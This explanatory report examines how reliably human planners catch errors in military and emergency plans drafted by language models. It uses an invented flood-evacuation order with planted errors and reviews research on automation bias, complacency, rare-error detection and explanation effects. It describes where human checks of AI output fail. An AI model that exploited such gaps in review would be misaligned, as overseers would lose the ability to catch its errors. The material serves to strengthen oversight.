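# How well human planners can check plans drafted by generative AI

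## What planners ask of a language model and what checking its draft involves

Military planning turns a goal from a higher authority into orders that units can carry out. Planners on a commander's staff do most of this work. They study the situation, prepare options and write up the result for a decision. Since about 2023, some of them have used large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and write answers to requests in ordinary language, to write the first draft. This is a form of human-machine teaming, in which people and a machine each do part of the task and the people remain responsible for the result. In practice, that responsibility means reading the model's draft for errors before anyone acts on it, so a great deal depends on how many errors the reader catches.

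### The planning process

American headquarters that command forces from more than one service follow the joint planning process, which has seven steps. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) has an almost identical sequence.

Planning begins when a higher headquarters issues a directive and the commander gives the staff initial guidance. In mission analysis, the staff identifies the tasks the directive states or implies, what the force may not do, the time and units available, and what is not yet known. This analysis produces a mission statement and the commander's intent, which describes in a few sentences the purpose of the operation and the situation that should exist when it ends.

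Next the staff develops courses of action, normally several. Each is one option for carrying out the mission and states who does what, where, when and with which means. The staff then analyses each one, usually by wargaming. NATO describes the wargame as a series of cycles of action, reaction and counter-action, with specialists assessing the probable result after each cycle. The wargame mainly gives the staff deficiencies to correct, extra forces to request, casualty estimates, and points where the commander will need a "branch", an alternative prepared in advance. The staff compares the remaining courses of action, the commander chooses one, and planners turn it into a plan or order with annexes for fuel, communications, medical care and other subjects. NATO treats planning as continuous, with staffs revising the plan as circumstances change, so a staff that drafts with a model has new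 drafts to check for as long as the operation lasts.

Civilian emergency managers work much the same way. After a flood or a wildfire in the United States, an incident commander's team sets objectives, picks tactics, assigns crews and equipment, and writes an incident action plan for the next operational period, often 12 or 24 hours. These plans can fail for the same reasons, even though the team is dealing with a flood or fire rather than an opponent.

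### What models draft, and on which platforms

A model can supply text for each of these steps except the decision. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes an early trial of Hermes, an experimental model that volunteers from the company Scale AI prepared for an exercise at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. The volunteers loaded it with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. Students asked it to define terms such as "joint blockade", to describe an adversary's habits, such as how a given country employs its diesel submarines, and to give economic and political background. They used the answers to understand the problem, refine their own courses of action and develop the adversary's. Tadross worked for Scale AI, and the article does not count right and wrong answers, so it is evidence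 of what planners ask but not of how well the model answered.

Later systems produce something closer to a finished product. COA-GPT, an experimental system that Gallitelli (2025) used as a case study in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, generates several courses of action for a staff to consider. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) divides ordinary staff work into a requirement, its assignment, analysis, a deliverable such as a paper or course of action, and implementation, and sees room for automation at every stage. Canter, who has worked as a staff officer in the Pentagon and the White House, also reports that Pentagon staff officers still do essentially what their predecessors did in 1956, so the user numbers that officials quote are not good evidence that the work has changed.

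Palantir's Maven Smart System brings intelligence and other data streams together for commanders and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a program of record, with a settled place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Staffs now also use it for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Having one system is convenient, but it may leave a reviewer with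 fewer independent places to check a figure.

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 as a portal to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini and adding ChatGPT and Grok from August 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of some 3 million personnel have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. It also reports a plan to extend the models to secret and top-secret networks. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure from another official. Both figures cover all users, not just planners, since the department introduced the portal for back-office functions and other general tasks.

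Scale AI's platform for defence users is Donovan, which lets a staff query its documents through an LLM. It is less clear how widely staffs use it in late 2026. The company's current marketing material for planners, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, is based on Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit project at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. The 36% figure comes from advertising and refers to time, which a staff can also save by checking less.

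A reviewer who has learned one model's typical errors may soon have to check drafts from another, because the model behind a platform can change quickly. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in the Iran campaign. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all classified work off Anthropic's models within weeks. Pentagon strategy also calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

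### Why a fluent draft can be wrong

An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the request, any documents that come with it and the text so far. The software picks one, usually among the likelier, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training on enormous amounts of writing. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model towards outputs that human raters prefer. This process favours a true continuation only to the extent that it is also likely or well liked. The model can therefore present a fuel figure copied from a logistics report and one that merely has the usual size for such reports in equally confident prose. Jensen and Tadross give an early civilian example in which journalists asked a model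 for a quarterly report on the carmaker Tesla and got a well-written one with random profit figures.

How often this happens depends a lot on the model and the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite rates of roughly 27 to 85 per cent on short factual questions, but those come from an April 2025 benchmark and are weak evidence about the models now on military networks. Jensen and Tadross found in 2023 that LLMs struggled with distances and counting, but current models calculate well and can run a program to do the arithmetic. They still lack any fact they were not given, such as last night's fuel count or a remark the commander made at the morning briefing.

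### Four things to check

Scrutiny is a person's check of a draft for accuracy, relevance, feasibility and omissions before using it. Military staffs used similar checks long before LLMs. Under US joint doctrine, a course of action should be adequate to the mission, feasible, acceptable in cost and risk, distinguishable from the other options, and complete. Checking for relevance, feasibility and omissions closely resembles the tests of adequacy, feasibility and completeness. The doctrine's list has no separate test for accuracy, presumably because the officers who wrote the plan were expected to have looked up the facts.

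An invented case shows how differently the four behave. A battalion has to evacuate the 1,200 inhabitants of a river town, Velm, ahead of a flood. The commander has told the staff that the hospital's patients must leave first, because its generators will run dry at noon, and that everyone must be out before the bridge closes at 1800. A planner asks a model for a short order and gets this:

> 1. Mission. The battalion moves 1,200 civilians from Velm to the airfield, 60 km away across the bridge, before the bridge closes at 1800.
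>
> 2. Execution. Twenty trucks carry 20 passengers each and make three lifts, the first leaving at 0800. At an average of 40 km/h, each one-way trip takes one hour. The trucks load the northern district first, the centre second and the southern district third, to keep loading time short.
>
> 3. Sustainment. The trucks use the battalion's own fuel.
>
> 4. Reporting. Each lift reports departure and arrival to battalion headquarters.

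The driving time is wrong. Sixty kilometres at 40 km/h takes an hour and a half. Three lifts mean five one-way trips, so the driving alone takes seven and a half hours instead of five hours, and the last passengers arrive at 1530 at the earliest, not at 1300. A reviewer can find this error using only the draft and mental arithmetic, but would need a map to find an error in the distance.

The loading sequence is a fault of relevance. It may well be the quickest way to fill the trucks, but the hospital is in the southern district, and its patients would leave at 1400, two hours after the power fails. To see this, a reviewer has to know the commander's intent and the hospital's location, and the order contains neither. Loading time is easy to measure, so Gallitelli's warning about Vietnam applies here. The American command measured progress there by counting enemy dead, a number that was easy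 to collect but poorly connected to the purpose of the war.

The plan is infeasible because the battalion has too little fuel, although the plan's sentence about fuel is true. Suppose each truck burns 40 litres per 100 km, the battalion has 1,500 litres in all, and the airfield has none. Twenty trucks driving 300 km each need 2,400 litres. They would complete the second lift and be stranded at the airfield with nearly empty tanks while 400 people waited in Velm. To catch this, the reviewer needs the stock report and the consumption rate, and must think to calculate the fuel required and compare it with the stock.

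The omission is harder to spot, because there is no wrong sentence to stop at. The battalion's engineers have warned that the bridge might close hours early, and the order has no branch for that: no second route, no boats, no high ground in the town where people could wait. A reviewer finds the gap only by knowing of the warning, or by asking unprompted what happens if the bridge goes first. (The rest of what a real order would need, such as medical cover and a reception party, can sit in annexes here.)

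A wargame would probably expose the missing branch, because someone has to represent the river. It might also expose the fuel shortage. It would be less useful for checking the driving time if the players accepted the one-hour trip as given. NATO cautions that the trends operational analysis feeds into a wargame are only as good as the initial factors.

The detection rate is the share of a draft's errors that its reviewer finds. A planner who corrects only the driving time and signs the order has a detection rate of one in four, having missed the three errors that would leave people behind.

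### Complacency, bias and anchoring

A reviewer can also have all the necessary knowledge and fail to use it. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. A planner who has seen thirty drafts with correct driving times and doesn't check the times in the next one may be complacent. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than other evidence, either by following wrong advice or by missing something the output leaves out. In the Velm case, it might mean keeping to the three lifts despite having the fuel report open on the desk, or forgetting the engineers' warning about the bridge closing early because it isn't in the order.

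Anchoring means staying close to the first proposal seen even after reasons to abandon it appear. A plan drafted by a person, such as a colonel's sketch on a whiteboard, can cause it too. A planner who discovers the fuel shortage and starts cutting kilometres from the third lift, without considering whether those 400 people could walk to high ground, has anchored on using trucks.

Kane and Chaudhry expect the danger to grow when a model's recommendations are articulate and include precise coordinates and ranked targets, and Canter associates automation bias with high stress. These are informed warnings rather than measured results. Both articles also mention the opposite failure, where people distrust a sound output or work around the system. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the Velm order, that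 would include accepting the seat count, because twenty trucks carrying twenty passengers each can move 1,200 people in three trips.

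## Why a reviewer can miss errors

People disagree about how close a human check comes to appropriate reliance. Analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent group that wants the Pentagon to explore generative AI, took the optimistic view in *Beyond ChatGPT* (Breaking Defense, 2023). They said a knowledgeable person should always check a model's plan before anyone acts on it, just as a writer needs an editor. They accepted that this is slower than full automation, but expected it to take much less time than writing the plan from scratch.

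In *MIT Technology Review* in April 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubted that people who double-check a model can catch every mistake. She called human oversight "not always a meaningful mitigation" and argued that if a model draws on thousands of data points, nobody can go through them all to check whether its conclusion is wrong.

SCSP's claim is mostly about time and Khlaaf's is about errors, so both could be true, because a quick check can miss a great deal. SCSP assumes that someone who knows the trade can see a plan's faults by reading it, and that reviewers will keep that knowledge. Khlaaf assumes that checking a conclusion means going back through the evidence for it. This assumption is too strong for some claims, such as the driving time in the Velm order, but about right for a sentence such as "the enemy will probably defend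 the northern bank" if the model based it on three weeks of intelligence reports.

A reviewer might ask the model why it recommended a plan. Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin, three US Army researchers writing for the Modern War Institute, describe an officer at an Army workshop who worried about presenting an AI-generated course of action to his commander without being able to say why it was recommended. A model will generate an explanation on request, but the researchers warn that the explanation could also be a hallucination (something made up by the model). The reviewer would therefore have to check the explanation as well as the plan.

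### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants that run under automatic control, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, and then leave the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

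People are bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

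The operator also loses track of the process. Someone who runs a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of its current state, made up of earlier predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. Planners build a similar picture during mission analysis. A planner who worked out the Velm evacuation by hand would have had to ask how much fuel the trucks burn, but one who receives a finished order can read it through without thinking about fuel.

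Reviewers can miss errors because their own planning skills gradually fade without practice. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge feared that automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained from manual work, which the next generation would not have. Military staffs are at a similar stage, because most officers who now check a model's drafts learned to plan without one.

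Bainbridge's most serious irony is that if a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". It is only partly impossible for planners, because they may have information that the model lacks, such as the commander's remark about the hospital. Their check is most useful when they have such information.

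Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. An LLM's failures are hard to see because its prose is just as fluent when a fact is missing. However, her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and it gives no estimate of how much operators miss.

### Attention as the common cause

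Researchers long treated automation complacency and automation bias as separate failings. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that attention is central to each.

Researchers have found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once. Manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one, which is the easiest to neglect because it seems to need no supervision. Someone who has stopped checking a gauge doesn't see when it shows a fault, so the machine still seems reliable and there is no reason to start checking again. Automation bias can arise in a similar way. A planner may never open the fuel report because the draft seems to have settled the question, or may open it and not take in the figure.

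According to the review, complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

A later experiment supports the attention account less well. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants overlooked prescribing errors that the software had not flagged, and they acted on alerts that were wrong. But harder tasks and interruptions did not change how often they did so, although both should have made these mistakes more common if competition for attention were the whole explanation. Reducing interruptions may therefore protect a reviewer less than the theory suggests. When the software's alerts were right, participants still made far fewer prescribing errors.

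### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and know it mainly from visual search, in which people check a series of pictures for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rare can by itself raise the share people miss from 10% to 30 or 40%.

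Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets were rare, appearing in 1 to 30% of trials, with one where they appeared in about half. They analysed the results using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell a target from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before reporting one). When targets were rare, sensitivity hardly changed; the difference was 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But the criterion became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations, which means people could still recognise targets but were more reluctant to report them. Similarly, a planner in a headquarters might find a distance slightly odd but let it pass because the distances have always been right.

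The true effect may be smaller than estimated. The measured effect was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether their answer was correct, feedback that planners seldom get. Small studies also reported bigger shifts than large ones, which can be a sign of publication bias. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data the analysis needed.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, telling reviewers to be more suspicious will not help much, because reviewers who miss errors are usually thinking about something else.

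Expertise does little to stop people missing rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show this effect too, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The effect also seems to apply to each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If wrong map references are rare, a planner may still miss one despite regularly finding arithmetic errors.

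### From instruments to text

Much of this evidence comes from people watching instruments or searching pictures, which differs from reading a draft order. The half-hour limit on vigilance is the finding that applies least to reviewing a draft, because a reader can slow down or go back, while an operator who looks away can miss a brief signal for good. The limit would apply better to a watch officer who follows a stream of model-written updates all night.

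It is harder to say how far the low-prevalence effect applies to reviewing plans. People in the experiments answered yes or no for each picture, sometimes under time pressure. Caruso and colleagues mention habitual key presses as one influence on the effect, but planners don't press a key after every sentence they read. It is also not obvious what "rare" means in a document. If 2% of claims are wrong and a draft contains 20 claims, about a third of drafts contain an error, so a reviewer would meet errors fairly often. Sorting email is a closer comparison, and email attacks are also more likely to succeed when they are rare.

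The research on complacency and bias is closer to the planner's situation. In many of the complacency experiments, people watched simulated instruments while doing another task by hand, which is somewhat like an officer checking a draft between two meetings. The bias studies used decision aids, and a draft course of action is a kind of decision aid. Bainbridge's points about knowledge and skill apply best to planners, because they concern what the reviewer knows and do not depend on the display.

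People read differently when they proofread, skim or read for meaning, and in normal reading they often fail to notice errors at all, according to *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019). The paper studies errors that change the form of a word, such as misspellings. A wrong fuel figure isn't misspelled, so the reader has even fewer signs of a mistake.

Some direct evidence comes from studies of people reviewing AI output. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) applies human-factors research to people who now evaluate a model's work instead of producing their own. It cites studies in which programmers reported skimming generated code instead of reading it rigorously, and in which advertising writers, including experts, trusted AI drafts too much and revised them too little. The programmers were describing their own behaviour, so their accounts are evidence that they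 skim but don't measure how many errors they miss as a result.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

If a share *p* of the claims in a draft are wrong, and the reviewer finds and corrects a share *d* of those, the error rate after review is *p*(1 − *d*), so a lower detection rate leaves more errors in the plan.

A hypothetical planning staff receives 10 drafts with 20 claims each. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the 200 claims contain 4 errors on average. The reviewer finds 2.4 of them and misses 1.6, which lowers the error rate to 0.8%. If errors occur independently, the chance that all 20 claims in a draft are right rises from about 67% (0.98<sup>20</sup>) before review to about 85% (0.992<sup>20</sup>) afterwards. The chance that all 10 drafts are free of error rises from about 2% to only about 20%, so the staff still sends out at least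 one error in about four batches out of five.

A detection rate of 60% is generous. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. At a detection rate of 30%, a draft would have about a 75% chance of being free of errors after review.

The obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer, who helps to the extent that they find errors the first one missed. In the table, each reviewer working alone detects 60% of errors.

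| Review | Errors left in 200 claims | Chance that a draft is free of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 67% |
| One reviewer | 1.6 | 85% |
| Two, independent of each other | 0.64 | 94% |
| Two, with some errors hard for both | 1.28 | 88% |
| Two, who miss the same errors | 1.6 | 85% |

Two reviewers are independent if the second is as likely to find an error the first one missed as any other error. Reviewers who never speak to each other may still not be independent, because some errors are harder to find. Suppose half the errors in a plan are easy to find, such as a wrong driving time, and every reviewer finds them. The other half are like a wrong distance, which each reviewer finds only one time in five because most people don't check a map. Each reviewer finds 60% of the errors overall. But the first finds all the easy ones, so the second finds only 20% of those left, rather than 60%.

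Real pairs of reviewers probably fall between the extremes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, so their misses overlapped only in part. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers' misses may overlap more or less. The evidence from visual search is discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together was among the remedies that failed to improve detection of rare targets.

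The formula counts only wrong claims, so it leaves out omissions such as the missing branch for the bridge. It also treats *d* as fixed, although complacency and the low-prevalence effect both suggest that *d* falls as the model improves. Suppose a new model gets only 0.5% of claims wrong, and the reviewer, who now seldom finds anything, catches 30% of errors instead of 60%. The errors left in 200 claims fall from 1.6 to 0.7, but would have fallen to 0.4 if the reviewer had stayed alert. Complacency can't cancel the whole improvement here, because even without review the new model's drafts would contain only one error on average, fewer than the 1.6 left before. The staff could still be worse off if the remaining errors were more serious or harder to fix than those they used to miss.

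### When checking saves time

SCSP's claim about time holds only if writing the request, waiting for the draft, reviewing it and repairing it take less time than drafting unaided. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tests this with figures from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft that GPT-5 produced in about four and a half minutes. If no draft needed repair, the work would go 3.6 times as fast. But GPT-5's draft was rated above the expert's own work only 39% of the time. If the expert had to redo all the others from scratch, the process would take an average of 360 minutes, about a tenth less than working unaided. A better model would reduce the repairs, but review would still take 109 minutes.

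These figures support SCSP's claim about time, but they assume that the review finds every fault. They also come from office work, so they don't measure how quickly people can review plans with real military tools. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when they spend less time checking. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding a fault within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding the fault after about 4.6 minutes and an 84% chance after twice as long. In this model, doubling one reviewer's time improves the chance of finding a fault as much as adding an independent second reviewer.

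Much of the disagreement between SCSP and Khlaaf is about κ, the time a reviewer needs to check a claim. Checking the driving time in the Velm order takes a few seconds. Checking a conclusion that rests on thousands of reports could take weeks, and a reviewer who has no access to the evidence can't check it at all.

Lijo also calculates how much a reviewer would check if they weighed the time it takes against the harm from a missed error. As the model improves, this reviewer checks less, and the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same. The better model makes the work faster but no more accurate, until errors become so rare that checking is no longer worth the time. In Lijo's example, where a missed error wastes ten hours, this happens when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. An error in an evacuation order can do far more harm than wasting ten hours, so the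 staff would have to keep checking even if the model were much more reliable than that.

A reviewer who trusts the model too much appears to save time but loses it overall. In the same example, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of work per draft, but the total time rises by 33.5 minutes once the time lost to extra missed errors is included.

These results describe an ideal reviewer. Lijo's own experiment tested an AI reviewer that checked figures in short financial briefs against company filings. About 30% of the briefs contained an error. No errors got through when the prompt gave the true error rate. When it gave a rate of 3% instead, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the 40.

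Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which management consultants worked on a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had the model and some advice on using it took 26 minutes, compared with 38 for those without it, but only 60% of them reached the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worthwhile only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

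## Laboratory studies of people judging AI plans and advice

A reviewer's detection rate is hard to measure at work because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real plan. In a laboratory, researchers know which outputs are wrong and can count how many people accept them. They can also randomly assign participants to different conditions, such as with or without an explanation. If the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the condition caused the difference.

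These experiments share some weaknesses. Most participants were students, members of the public, or people paid to take part through the website Prolific, and none of the studies set out to recruit working planners. The tasks took seconds or minutes, and a mistake cost at most a small bonus. The AI was usually wrong about half the time, which probably makes participants look better at catching errors than reviewers on a staff would be, because rare errors are easier to miss.

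### Judging whole plans

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing how a human planner reviews a plan, though it had only 30 participants. They saw plans, written as lists of moves, for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers, and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting faulty ones. They judged two plans from each of four automated planners. One was a classical solver, a program that searches systematically for the shortest plan that reaches the goal, and its plans were always correct. The other three were versions of GPT-4o, each with one correct plan and one faulty one. The first version gave only the plan, the second added an explanation, and the third rewrote the plan from a step the participant chose.

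Participants judged an average of 1.52 of the two plain GPT-4o plans correctly, so they must have rejected at least 52% of the faulty ones. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because they also rejected some correct plans. The solver's plans were all correct, and participants averaged 1.76 out of two on them, so they wrongly rejected about 12%. If they rejected GPT-4o's correct plans at the same rate, they caught about 64% of its faulty ones. Everything they needed for the check was on the screen, as with the driving time in the Velm order, so this was an easier test than looking for a fuel shortage.

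With explanations, the average rose from 1.52 to 1.76. But the researchers had written these explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. Even after reading the answer, people misjudged 12% of the plans. The result shows that an accurate assessment helps people judge a plan, but a model may not be able to provide one for its own plan.

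When participants could have the plan rewritten, they averaged only 1.38, although they reported slightly more trust in the planner. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has fewer errors, even though the same model wrote the revision. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this explanation needs to be tested in a larger study.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) let some people change a plan as well as judge it. Their 248 participants used a GPT-3.5 assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. For each task, the assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups: one could edit the plans, one could supervise their execution, one could do both and one could do neither. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

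When the original plan was good, participants' trust matched its quality in 75 to 97% of cases, depending on the task and group. When the plan was flawed, it did so in 3 to 27% of cases, because most people trusted whatever plan they got. These figures are a little unfair to participants, since the researchers counted any plan below the top rating as flawed. The flawed plan for the credit card task still produced the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was fairly reasonable.

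The currency task is a better test. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the assistant could perform only one action per step, so the unedited plan failed every time. Yet 80 to 89% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it. Of those who could edit it, only 10 to 13% got both transactions done correctly, although a tutorial had explained this limit. One participant wrote about the planning stage, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

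Supervising the execution helped in one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the user's request. Only 3 to 6% of unsupervised trips had a correct result, compared with 22 to 23% of supervised ones. More than three-quarters of the supervisors finished with a wrong result, even though they could correct each step. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3.5, but people would not necessarily notice a larger share of those that remain.

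### When explanations help

Reviewers who can't easily check a plan may rely on the model's explanation instead. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well this works. The 125 participants were high-school graduates who knew some science but could seldom solve the problems, which came from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

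One group of 25 saw only the problem and the answer. A second group also saw the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before giving its answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth read an explanation that argued for the answer, and a fifth read arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
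| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces also make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of four or seven points could easily be due to chance.

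When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. This comparison was not randomised, and most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore have been a useful warning that the answer was wrong, but participants had little reason to trust an answer because its trace was clear.

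The best form of explanation also seemed to depend on what the participant knew. People who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time judged 47% correctly without an explanation and 64% with arguments for and against. These subgroups were small, so the figures are rough. Experienced planners are probably in the second group for much of a long order, because they could work out whether it is sound but don't have time.

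Chen and colleagues' explanations helped more than most of these, probably because they came from a person who had checked the plan. Palod and colleagues' explanations came from models, and the answers might not have been checked. A planner who asks a model to justify its course of action gets the same kind of explanation, so it seems safer to ask for the case against the plan as well.

### Consulting the AI before answering

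People may also use an AI's answer instead of working out their own. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They regard it as broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning about the problem altogether.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven short questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. A well-known question of this type asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the right answer is five. About two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others.

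People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. This figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were tempting and many people would have given them anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, because who had the chatbot and when it was wrong were both determined at random.

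Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77%, even though about half of what it told them was wrong. These ratings suggest that most people didn't know when the chatbot was wrong, although Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* described the finding to defence readers as people relying on AI even when they know it is wrong.

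A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. The people with limited time answered fewer questions correctly, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% compared with 75%). Like the prescribing experiment, this result fits poorly with the theory that people rely too much on machines mainly because they have too much to attend to.

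The third experiment tested whether people check more when they have a reason to. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those given these incentives and feedback rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for those without them. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

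Experiments with very low stakes may therefore exaggerate how uncritical planners would be. But Shaw and Nave introduced the 20-cent payment and the feedback together, so it is unclear which one helped. Planners have far stronger reasons to be careful than a small payment, but they rarely learn within seconds whether a judgement was right. Even with both payment and feedback, participants followed 58% of the wrong answers they saw.

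### Getting advice after a first answer

People rely less on advice when they have already committed to an answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received a recommendation, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

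Participants changed their answer in only 23% of the rounds with advice. They changed it more often when the source was well tested. Human analysts were slightly more persuasive than the AI when well tested, but the AI was more persuasive when the source was still in testing. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice from any source that seems competent.

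People with moderate experience of AI relied on its advice most. Horowitz and Kahn scored people on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They estimated that the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. They attribute the peak to beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

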